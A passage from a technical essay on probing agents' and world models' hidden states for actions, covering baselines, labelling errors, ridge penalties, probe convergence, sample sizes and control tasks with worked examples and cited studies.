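The score depends on the decoder. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state to predict the direction in which the agent would step onto each square, and trained matching probes on the raw board as a baseline. They scored each direction by F1, which combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. With one square as input, the score for "up" was 0.84 on the third layer and 0 on the board. With a 3-by-3 patch of squares, the scores were 0.87 and 0.33. Comparing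 the 3-by-3 probe on the hidden state with the one-square probe on the board would have exaggerated what the hidden state adds.

Even with a matched baseline, a higher score on the hidden state can have two explanations. In a network without memory, the state can't contain more information about the action than the input does, so a higher score means the network has made the information easier to extract. A recurrent network's state may also contain information that the current input lacks. Chung and colleagues faced this ambiguity when predicting all of an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. For two agents that don't search ahead explicitly, access to the hidden state improved accuracy moderately. They note that the states may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

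Their result for MuZero, a program that searches ahead with a learned model of the game, shows that a baseline can be weak even when its input contains the answer. A decoder given the board and the current action predicted all five moves correctly in 40% of cases, compared with 87% when it was also given the line of play that the search had visited most often. Sokoban is deterministic, and the agent always took its preferred action. If its search was also deterministic, the board largely determined the five moves, and the decoder failed in the other 60% of cases because the moves are hard to compute.

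A more decisive test uses situations in which the current observation doesn't determine the action, such as the junction in Schlegel and colleagues' T-shaped maze. The first observation in the maze is a cue that shows whether the goal lies to the north or south, but the junction at the far end looks the same in both cases. Suppose an agent has learned the task perfectly and still acts at random 10% of the time. At the junction, it goes north with probability 0.925 if the cue was north and 0.025 if it was south. A decoder given only the junction observation can be right at most 47.5% of the time. It can reach 92.5% if it is instead given a state that contains the cue, so a score near that figure has to come from memory.

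Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a real robot in *Chameleon*. In one task, the robot watches a person hide a ball under one of three cups and shuffle the cups, then must choose the cup with the ball. The moment of choice is an aliased decision state, meaning that the observation is nearly the same whatever happened earlier, but the correct action depends on what happened. Let $z$ be the hidden fact about the episode that determines the correct action, such as which cup has the ball. Two annotators marked each decision time by hand as the first frame in which the evidence had ended and the arm had reached a standard pose. The demonstrations used every value of $z$ equally often, so that a policy couldn't gain by favouring one option.

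Guo and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict $z$, once from the network's encoding of the current observation and once from its final memory state, and tested them on new episodes:

| Task | Test states | Chance | Current observation | Memory state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell game | 30 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 83.3% |
| Adding seasonings in order | 270 | 3.7% | 37.4% | 98.5% |

Memory clearly adds something in both tasks, but the samples are small. In the shell game, the scores are 14 out of 30 for the current observation and 25 out of 30 for memory. Someone guessing at random would get at least 14 about 9% of the time, so we can't tell from this test whether the current observation reveals the cup. The 95% interval for the memory score is roughly 66% to 93%. The seasoning task has more test states, but Guo and colleagues count several decisions from one episode as separate samples,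 and these are unlikely to be independent.

In the seasoning task, the current observation gives a score ten times the stated chance rate. Scenes that look alike to a person may still differ in ways a probe can use, such as the level in a jar. The chance rate may also be too low. It assumes 27 equally likely orderings, but Guo and colleagues elsewhere define $z$ as the set of steps already completed, which would probably be easier to guess. The researcher therefore has to measure the observation baseline on the aliased states rather than assume it equals chance. In a simulator, the researcher can make the final observations identical by construction.

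The probe's label in this study is also the fact that determines the correct action, not the action the robot took. The robot chose the correct cup in 86.1% of the attempts it carried out properly. In the rest, its memory might have identified the correct cup even though its arm went to another. A study of action identity should use the robot's choice as the label.

### Repeated actions and misplaced labels

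Agents often repeat the same action. Baker and colleagues note that collecting one log in Minecraft takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions at 20 actions a second. In such a run, a rule that copies the previous action is right on 59 of 60 steps, or 98%. If the hidden state contains the previous action, a probe for the next one can score almost as well without finding any trace of a decision. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline that receives the previous action along with the observation, as Chung and colleagues' baseline received the current action. Reporting accuracy separately on the steps where the action changed also helps, because copying always fails there.

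Repetition can also hide a labelling error. If each state is paired with the action from one step earlier, 59 of the 60 labels in the run may still be right. With independent random actions, the same mistake would reduce the score to chance. The mistake is easy to make because conventions differ. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of world models, uses $a_t$ for the action between states $t-1$ and $t$, while Baker and colleagues use it for the action between observations $t$ and $t+1$. Refitting the probe with the labels shifted one step in each direction will usually reveal the error, especially on steps where the action changes.

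Frame skipping, or keeping only every few frames, raises a similar difficulty. Guo and colleagues use every fourth step of robot data that runs at 30 steps a second. Consecutive remaining states are then four original steps apart, and "the action" between them could mean the first command, the last or the whole sequence. Consider an agent that takes three independent steps on an open line, each equally likely to be left or right. A record of every position identifies the first step with certainty, but if only the start and end positions remain, the best guess about that step is right 75% of the time, and the information about it falls from 1 bit to 0.31.

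A longer gap between observations can also help. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* compares representations built from observations one step apart and three steps apart, using the same probe to predict the current action. The three-step version gave a higher $R^2$ in all three domains. The paper suggests this is because a longer gap makes the action's visible effects larger. Correlation between successive actions may also contribute, since the later movement then provides evidence about the first action.

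Labels inferred from video lower the best possible score further. *Agentic World Modeling* warns that the errors of inferred labels accumulate in unusual situations, where reliable labels matter most. If a researcher used Baker and colleagues' network to label similar footage, a decoder that always named the true keypress would match only about 90.6% of the labels.

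## Fitting the fixed linear probe

After settling the target, the moment and the ceiling, the researcher fits the probe. This involves recording the states, splitting them by episode, standardising them, setting a penalty on the weights, training until the fit stops changing, and reporting the score with an interval. Several ordinary choices in this process can lower the score without any change in the network. It is best to write down every setting before seeing a result, because otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the probe until it produces the expected result.

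### A difference that came from the probe

LeWorldModel is a world model that turns each video frame into a vector of 192 numbers and predicts the next vector from recent vectors and the action. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt it for TwoRoom, a simulation of a point moving between two rooms joined by one door. Singh trained one version from the published configuration files and another after correcting four details of data processing that those files left out. During training, Singh repeatedly measured how well a linear probe could predict the point's position from the vectors. The probe's $R^2$ ranged from 0.9922 to 0.9974 for the uncorrected version and from 0.9305 to 0.9525 for the corrected one, so the corrections seemed to have lowered $R^2$ by about 0.05.

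Singh then tested both versions on the same 4,000 frames, fitting a ridge regression to 80% of them and scoring it on the rest. The scores were 0.9977 and 0.9971, and a small neural network scored 0.9994 on both. Singh argues that the ridge penalty had dominated the in-training probe's fit because that probe had far fewer examples for 192 dimensions. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because Singh had also repaired a normalisation layer in both networks before the second measurement. The corrected version spread its vectors over more directions (effectively 67.8 of the 192, against 18.6), which may be why the penalty lowered its score more.

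Singh also probed for the sum of the actions taken between two recorded states. For the uncorrected version, a linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.929 from the pair of states and 0.898 from their difference. For the corrected version, the scores were 0.913 and 0.884. In TwoRoom, the point's displacement is a fixed speed times the summed action. If a network encodes position almost linearly, a linear probe can therefore also recover the action from the change in position, as on the open line in the earlier example.

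The difference probe is a special case of the pair probe, with equal and opposite weights on the two states. The pair probe's extra 0.03 may come from position itself, since a point heading through a door to a target tends to move in particular directions from particular places. A probe on the earlier state alone would measure this effect. All these results come from a single training seed, so the 0.016 gap between the two versions' pair scores may be variation between training runs.

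Small differences between published scores need the same caution. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that the action scores of four LeWorldModel variants differed by at most 0.03. That comparison is informative only because all four scores came from the same protocol. For Singh's corrected network, the scores from the in-training probe and the common protocol differed by more than 0.03.

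### Recording the states and splitting the episodes

The researcher runs the network as in normal use and stores the hidden state and action at each step, together with the policy's probabilities, the episode number and the step number. Faults in the recorded states can go unnoticed. Singh's networks used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations with the current batch's statistics during training and with stored averages afterwards. The stored averages were out of date relative to the weights, and the symptom was a prediction loss up to 300 times higher in evaluation mode than in training mode on the same data. When Singh recomputed the averages without changing any weights, the action score rose from 0.873 to 0.913. The position scores did not change, which Singh attributes to the ridge probe standardising its inputs. A good score for one variable therefore does not show that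 the recorded states are sound for another.

Next, the researcher assigns whole episodes to the training, validation and test sets. Consecutive states are often nearly identical and have the same action. If the researcher randomly assigns 80% of individual steps to the training set, 96% of test steps in the middle of an episode will have at least one immediate neighbour in that set. The probe can then score well by recognising the episode, even if nothing it has learned applies to new ones. Splitting the same data by episode reveals the error, because the score falls sharply.

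Singh describes a split by frames. The TwoRoom dataset has 10,000 episodes averaging 92 frames each. If the 4,000 frames came evenly from all the episodes, most episodes supplied at most one frame, so the two sides of the split shared few episodes. The overlap would be larger if the frames came from a small held-out group of episodes.

### Scaling the features and setting the penalty

To standardise a feature, the researcher subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, using values estimated from the training episodes only. Estimating them from all the data would leak information about the test set into the fit. This leak usually has little effect, but leaving the features unscaled can prevent the probe from detecting an action at all.

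Suppose that a single feature with mean zero and variance $s^2$ determines a continuous action exactly, and that ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared weight. The fitted weight is then the correct one multiplied by

$$c = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda},$$

and $R^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 1, $R^2$ is 0.99. If the network stores the same information with a standard deviation of 0.1, $R^2$ falls to 0.17, and at 0.01 it is 0.002. A researcher can detect this by multiplying all the states by a constant and refitting, since the score should stay the same. The training score will be low too, which distinguishes this problem from overfitting.

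Standardising each feature separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the action may depend on a combination of features that varies very little. On the open line, the old and new coordinates have a correlation of 0.92. After standardisation, their sum direction has a variance of 1.92 and their difference direction only 0.08, but the difference identifies the step. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ removes 5% of the weight along the sum and more than half along the difference. Probes that read two successive states of a world model are especially prone to this problem, since successive states are usually very similar.

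The researcher can fix a single value of $\lambda$ for all layers, or fix a list of values and choose the one with the lowest log-loss on the validation episodes for each layer. A single value is simpler, but it may suit one layer and keep the probe from decoding the action in another. I expect fewer false nulls with a list, and the selection rule is still the same for every layer even if the chosen value differs. If the chosen value is the largest or smallest on the list, the list covers too narrow a range.

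Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used no penalty by default and also tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They predicted parts of speech from a language model and wanted probes with high selectivity, meaning probes that couldn't also memorise random labels. Their linear probe was 97.2% accurate by default, 97.1% with dropout (randomly switching off inputs during training) and 97.0% with a restricted weight matrix. Settings like these matter little when the signal is so strong, but they could matter when an action signal is only a few points above chance.

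Some programs add the penalty to the average loss and others to the total, so the same $\lambda$ can differ in effect by a factor of the number of examples. Researchers should therefore publish the loss formula along with the value of $\lambda$.

### Training until the fit stops changing

Ending training too early can also hide an action. If the weights start at zero, stopping early leaves them small, much as a strong penalty would. Gradient descent also learns low-variance directions last. On the standardised open line, with a step size of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, the weight along the sum direction gets within 1% of its final value after 22 steps, while the weight along the difference direction needs about 550. After 50 steps, the difference weight, which identifies the action, has reached only a third of its final value.

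A training loss that is still falling at the end is one symptom of an incomplete fit, and disagreement between runs is another. With a convex loss and a penalty on the squared weights, there is exactly one best set of weights, so two runs from different starting points should agree closely. Without a penalty, there may be no best set. If a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle.

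Hewitt and Liang's default rule halves the learning rate whenever a pass through the data fails to reduce the loss on the development set, and stops training after four such passes in a row. They also tried fixed limits ranging from 1,500 to 50,000 steps, the shortest of which is less than one pass through their data. A fixed limit is a form of regularisation, so the researcher chooses it in advance, along with the penalty.

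### Why a perfect training score means little

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let $C(p, N)$ be the number of two-class labellings of $p$ points in $N$ dimensions that some hyperplane through the origin separates. Now add a point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the new set. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so this happens for $C(p, N-1)$ labellings. Therefore

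$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1),$$

which leads to

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

A probe with $d$ features and an offset is equivalent to a hyperplane through the origin in $d+1$ dimensions, since the offset acts as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. Of the $2^p$ possible labellings, the fraction that the probe can fit perfectly is

$$2^{1-p}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

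This equals 1 for every $p$ up to $d+1$, and exactly one half at $p = 2(d+1)$.

| | $d = 192$ | $d = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every labelling is separable up to | 193 points | 2,049 points |
| Half of all labellings are separable at | 386 points | 4,098 points |

The change between these regimes is abrupt. With 192 features, more than 99.999% of all labellings are separable at 300 training steps, and almost none are at 500. A probe that correctly classifies the action on 193 training steps from LeWorldModel could therefore have fit random labels just as well. The same holds for 2,049 steps with one layer of the Sokoban agent, which has 2,048 activations. With more than two actions, or with continuous actions, a probe can still fit any labels on up to $d+1$ steps, because an affine map can take any values at $d+1$ points in general position.

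Points are in general position here if no $k \le d+1$ of them lie in a flat space of dimension less than $k-1$. The ring example breaks this condition. With both positions one-hot coded, it has 16 transitions in 16 dimensions, fewer than the limit of 17, yet no linear rule classifies them all. Real states can also break it, for instance if the agent meets an identical state twice and acts differently. So if a lightly penalised probe can't fit fewer than $d+1$ training steps, the researcher should check for repeated states, a structure like the ring's, or training that ended too soon.

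### How many examples the probe needs

A probe with perfect training accuracy and chance accuracy on new episodes may have had nothing to find, or too few examples to find it. Consider a constructed case with two equally common actions. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the action shifts the average state by 0.5 in one direction or the opposite one. The best possible accuracy is 69.1%. Suppose that the probe estimates the direction from the difference between the average states for the two actions, which is the direction that ridge regression approaches under a very strong penalty. With $n$ training examples, its accuracy on new data is approximately

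$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 + d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training examples | Accuracy, $d = 192$ | Accuracy, $d = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 59.0% | 53.1% |
| 2,000 | 66.5% | 58.8% |
| 20,000 | 68.8% | 66.3% |

The information is the same in every cell, but with 2,048 features and 200 examples the probe is right only 53.1% of the time, which is too close to chance to tell apart with a test set of a few hundred steps. These figures apply only if the examples are independent. Taking 2,000 consecutive steps from a few episodes gives the probe much less to learn from than taking 2,000 steps from separate episodes.

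*On the data requirements of probing* proposes a way to choose the size of the training set from a small pilot study. The researcher runs two probes that differ in one respect, such as the network they read, and measures the gap between their accuracies. The training set should then be large enough to bring each probe within half that gap of its best possible accuracy. To get a number, the paper uses a standard bound for a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in accuracy is at most

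$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The required $n$ is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The recommended number of examples was about 22,000 for a pilot gap of 13.1 points and about 325,000 for a gap of 3.4 points.

These figures rest on a mistake in counting the classifiers. For $D$ features and weights stored in 32 bits, the paper takes $|\mathcal{F}| = 2^{32} \times (D+1)$. But each of the $D+1$ weights can vary independently, so the count should be $(2^{32})^{D+1}$. With 4,096 features and 65,536 examples, the paper's count gives a bound of 0.039, while the correct count gives about 1.7, which doesn't limit accuracy because accuracy cannot exceed 1. The recommendations are therefore a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee.

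The paper's experiments are still useful because they measure statistical power directly. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In one experiment, linear probes predicted a sentence's tense from representations produced by the language model BERT and by GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect reliably that BERT did better, but 4,096 were enough. The probes were trained on 16,384 sentences, far fewer than the 158,000 to 4.6 million that the rule recommended for the same comparison. In another experiment, even 16,384 test sentences weren't enough to detect a difference between a linear probe and a small neural network at identifying swapped words. The paper treats this as a sign that the two don't really differ, and warns that the rule's huge recommendations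 are meaningless in such cases.

### Rare actions and the reported score

Suppose a language-model agent calls a search tool on 2% of its steps. One feature of its hidden state is on in 80% of those steps and in 4% of the others. When the feature is on, the probability of a search is only 29%, so a well-fitted probe never predicts one. The probe's accuracy is 98%, the same as the majority baseline. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each action separately, is 50%. Both figures look like a null result, although the feature removes about 40% of the uncertainty about the action.

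Log-loss, the cross-entropy on new data, shows whether the probe uses the feature to predict searches. A probe that always gives a search its overall frequency of 2% has a log-loss of 0.141 bits per step, and a probe that uses the feature has 0.085. Alternatively, the researcher can weight the training examples so that each type of action has the same total weight. The probe then predicts a search whenever the feature is on and has a balanced accuracy of 88%. Weighting distorts the predicted probabilities, so the log-loss should come from an unweighted fit.

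Rare actions also reduce the effective size of the dataset. Out of 5,000 steps, only 100 would be searches, which is fewer than the 192 features of a LeWorldModel state. If those searches come from a few episodes, splitting the data by episode may leave almost none in the test set. The researcher should count the examples of each action, and the episodes they come from, in each part of the split.

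The confidence interval around the score has to account for correlation between steps in the same episode. Suppose a probe is 60% accurate on 50 test episodes of 100 steps each. If the 5,000 steps were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. If the probe's successes on any two steps of an episode have correlation $\rho$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of steps per episode. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes this factor 10.9 and raises the standard error to 2.3 points. Detecting an accuracy of 30% against a majority baseline of 25% with 80% power requires about 610 independent steps, or about 67 of these episodes with the same correlation.

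The researcher can repeatedly resample the test episodes with replacement, recompute the score for each resampled set, and report the range that covers the middle 95% of the scores. This range measures uncertainty about one trained network. To make a claim about the training method, the researcher has to train several networks from different seeds and fit a probe to each. Refitting the probe to the same network with different seeds isn't enough, because it mainly tests whether the fitting converged.

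### A probe fixed in advance

*OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of representing the action between two video frames, using the same probe settings for each. Its method adapts V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on large amounts of video, and produces 640 numbers for each pair of frames. The paper compares this method with the unadapted V-JEPA 2 and with two models that compress the action into 32 numbers.

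Li and colleagues used a linear probe with all weights starting at zero. They standardised its inputs with means and standard deviations from 20,000 training samples, and did the same for continuous targets. They trained every probe for 50 passes through the data using AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 and batches of 4,096. They didn't use early stopping and reported the score after the last pass, so they couldn't pick the pass with the best score. They averaged scores over three probe seeds on a fixed test set. For most datasets, they tested the probe on scenes it hadn't seen in training. For two robot datasets, they used new episodes in familiar scenes, which is an easier test.

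Across 12 datasets with continuous actions, OnlyAct averaged an $R^2$ of 0.490, compared with 0.347 for the unadapted V-JEPA 2 and 0.211 and 0.067 for the two compressed representations. For a game dataset with 15 discrete actions, Li and colleagues reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all actions with equal weight, however rare the action. OnlyAct scored 0.200 and a random representation scored 0.073.

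Fixed settings make these comparisons easier to trust, but they suit some representations better than others. The weight decay is very weak. At that learning rate it shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per update, or about 0.25% over the 250 updates that a training set of 20,000 pairs would give. Training also stops after 50 passes whether or not the probe has converged. The spread between probe seeds was at most 0.03, and much of that probably reflects unfinished or noisy optimisation, since every probe started from zero on a convex problem.

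Because the penalty is so weak, uninformative features lower the score on new data. An unpenalised regression on $d$ uninformative features and $N$ examples has an expected $R^2$ of about $-d/(N-d)$ on new data. For 10,000 examples, that is $-0.07$ with 640 features and $-0.003$ with 32. Li and colleagues' random representation averaged $-0.083$, so the chance level for this probe is below zero, and it probably differs between the representations they compared. That difference would put OnlyAct at a disadvantage, so it can't explain OnlyAct's lead.

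The unadapted V-JEPA 2 scored $-0.131$ on the robot dataset DROID and $-0.368$ on another, RoboCasa, below both compressed representations on each dataset. A probe that ignored the states and always predicted the average action would have scored about zero, so these negative scores show that the fitted weights failed in the new scenes. Li and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence that the action information is unreliable, but the weights may have relied on features specific to the training scenes, or a stronger penalty might have recovered some of the action. With the probe's settings fixed, we can't distinguish these possibilities from an embedding that lacks the action information.

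## Checking a high score

Suppose an agent in a maze of 64 cells always makes the same move in the same cell, and its hidden state is a one-hot code of the cell. The state encodes only the agent's position, but a linear probe will still predict every move, because it has a separate weight for each cell and action and can store the table of moves in those weights. Testing on new episodes doesn't reveal this memorization, since the agent visits the same cells. The probe has learned the agent's policy from the training labels, so its perfect score doesn't show that the network has computed the move at this layer.

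### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn in this way. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads the hidden state at a word and chooses one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with probabilities that matched the real tag frequencies, so every occurrence of a word had the same tag. They trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

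The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word from the state and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that didn't occur in training.

Hewitt and Liang read the states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
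| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With default settings, the neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its tiny advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so linearity alone doesn't prevent a probe from learning the task.

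Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in the tagging task, as did a suitable penalty on the weights, though it was unclear in advance which penalty would work. Dropout was unreliable, raising the linear probe's selectivity but slightly lowering the neural-network probe's. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging.

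Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. This control was probably easier to learn than one with 45 tags because it had only three rules, so comparing selectivities between the two tasks makes little sense.

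### A control task for actions

To apply the method to actions, the researcher replaces words with situations that recur, such as the agent's cell or the exact observation. The researcher makes a table that assigns each situation one random action, drawn in proportion to how often the agent takes it. The agent visits some cells much more than others, which can skew the frequencies of the control labels. The researcher therefore redraws the table until these frequencies nearly match the real ones, so that the two tasks have similar majority baselines. The researcher then relabels every step from the table, fits the probe with the same settings and the same split by episode, and averages the result over several such tables.

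If a share $s$ of the test steps fall in situations that also occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability $m$ on the rest, the highest possible control accuracy is

$$s + (1-s)\,m.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $m = 0.25$, this is 92.5%. But exact Sokoban boards seldom repeat between levels. If only 5% of test steps show a board from the training set, no probe can exceed about 29% on the control, and selectivity will look high even for a probe with very high capacity. The agent's cell would be a better choice for Sokoban because it recurs often.

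In the 64-cell maze, the linear probe scores 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero. Now suppose the hidden state instead contains only four features, one per action, each of which is on when the network ranks that action highest, and that each action is the agent's move in 16 cells, all visited equally often. The probe still scores 100% on the real task, but on the control task the state is identical in all 16 cells that share a move, so the probe can do no better than predict the most common random label among them. It will be right a little under 40% of the time, which gives a selectivity of more than 60 points.

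In plain label shuffling, the researcher instead permutes the actions among all the steps, so two visits to the same cell can have different labels. The probe then has no fixed mapping from cells to actions to memorise, and on new episodes even a very large probe should do no better than the majority baseline. A higher score points to a mistake, such as testing the probe on its own training steps. But shuffling single steps won't expose the leak caused by splitting an episode between training and test data, because neighbouring steps no longer share a label. Swapping whole action sequences between episodes can expose that leak because it preserves the runs of repeated actions.

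In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to read positions and velocities from the states of three world models. They reported each error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets. Most position errors were between 0% and 7%, and velocity errors were between 3% and 22%. The probes therefore did much better than guessing, but this comparison can't show how much of the task they learned themselves.

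A probe may also score well by detecting timing, for instance if an agent tends to open every episode with the same few moves. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced a similar problem with language models. They copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But states from early in the reasoning produced correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating a state's position in the text.

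Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. In the first, all the states at one position shared a random label, much as all occurrences of a word did in Hewitt and Liang's control. Probes trained on these labels scored 0.615. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the success rate at that position but broke the link to individual states. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.552. The real probes scored 0.284 higher than this, and that gap must come from differences between states at the same position.

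For actions, the researcher can similarly shuffle the labels among visits to the same cell, or among steps at the same time in different episodes. The control probe can still learn the usual move in each cell, so the real probe's lead over it measures how much the state adds to the cell in predicting the move. This works only if the agent sometimes makes different moves in the same cell. In the 64-cell maze, the agent always makes the same move in a given cell, so shuffling within cells would leave every label unchanged.

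### When the state itself solves the control task

A third possible state in the maze contains both the cell code and the four action features. The probe again scores 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero, even though the network has encoded the action in the simplest possible form. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the probe computed the action itself, because the state may also contain what the control task requires.

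Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found this effect in the language model GPT-2. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict the tags from GPT-2's states. A logistic regression was right 48.8% of the time with GPT-2's trained weights and 35.8% after they reset the weights at random. A neural-network probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. These results show that the control score depends on the states as well as the probe, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's argument that only the probe can learn a control task.

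Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a state that encodes the task and a probe that learns it. They argue that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one that predicts best, however large it is. They also note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of the training labels. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one that memorises poorly, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation.

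Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction. They write the probe's cross-entropy as

$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) - I(a;h) + \mathrm{KL},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones on average. A low cross-entropy can come from a state with a lot of information about the action, or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. They show that a control task helps to separate the two if its labels are independent of the state. Shuffled labels meet this condition, but one fixed action per cell doesn't when the state encodes the cell. Their argument therefore doesn't answer the objection that the state may solve the control task.

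Control tasks are still a fair way to compare probes on the same states. Hewitt and Liang's 71.2% and 92.8% came from identical ELMo states, so the gap must come from the probes. A low control score also makes it unlikely that the probe memorised the real task cell by cell, but the probe could still have learned a simple rule from the agent's position. For example, if the state consists of two coordinates and the agent moves right whenever it is in the left half of the maze, a linear probe can learn that rule even though it can't memorise a random table.

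Comparing selectivity between layers is less reliable, because a probe may identify the cell more easily from one layer than from another. In ELMo, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the word's identity is harder to read from the second layer.

The researcher can train the probe on some cells and test it on others to distinguish the maze state that has only the cell code from the one that also has action features. The cell code doesn't help the probe in cells it hasn't seen, but the action features work equally well there.

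### Untrained networks and random features

Another check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and fit the same probe again. The new score shows how well the probe can do from the input and the architecture alone. For example, if a world model receives the action as an input, random layers will usually preserve information about it. A probe may then score almost as well on the untrained copy. If it does, its score on the trained model is no evidence that training caused the model to keep the action.

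On real part-of-speech tags, Li and colleagues' logistic regression scored 89.6% with GPT-2's trained weights and 38.8% with random ones. Hewitt and Liang found a much smaller gap, with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer and 96.3% for a baseline that kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Researchers should therefore state which weights they reset.

The penalty on the probe's weights can also affect the comparison. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) predicted the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from the features of DINOv3, an image network. With a fixed ridge penalty, the average $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The untrained features had less variance, so the same penalty shrank their contribution more. The untrained network reached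 0.66 when the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, which showed that the fixed penalty had exaggerated the benefit of training.

Kutluozen and colleagues also explain why random networks can do so well. Each unit of a random network computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate any sufficiently smooth target. A linear probe can therefore read the target accurately from a wide enough random network, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

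A linear probe can score high even on a network with random weights. One simulation used two hidden numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions transformed the numbers, and a small neural network processed the result. With random weights, the $R^2$ of a linear probe for the two numbers rose with the network's width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, you couldn't tell the random network from one trained to output the numbers by looking at the probe's score.

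The two networks did differ in reverse predictivity, which measures how well the property predicts the state. The same pair of tests appears in neuroscience. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* is one example: *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses regressions from a network's units to recorded neurons and from the neurons back to the units. For a property $z$ and a hidden state $h$, the reverse score is

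$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h \rVert^2},$$

where the matrix $W$ and the offset $\mu$ minimise the numerator. It is the share of the state's variance that a linear function of the property can explain. At a width of 1,024, the random network had a reverse score of about 0.2. The trained network scored 0.99 with a penalty on its weights during training and 0.78 without one, though a linear probe read both perfectly.

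If $z$ is a one-hot code of the action, the best prediction of the state is the average state for that action, $\bar h_a$. The formula then becomes

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\sum_a p(a)\,\lVert \bar h_a - \bar h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

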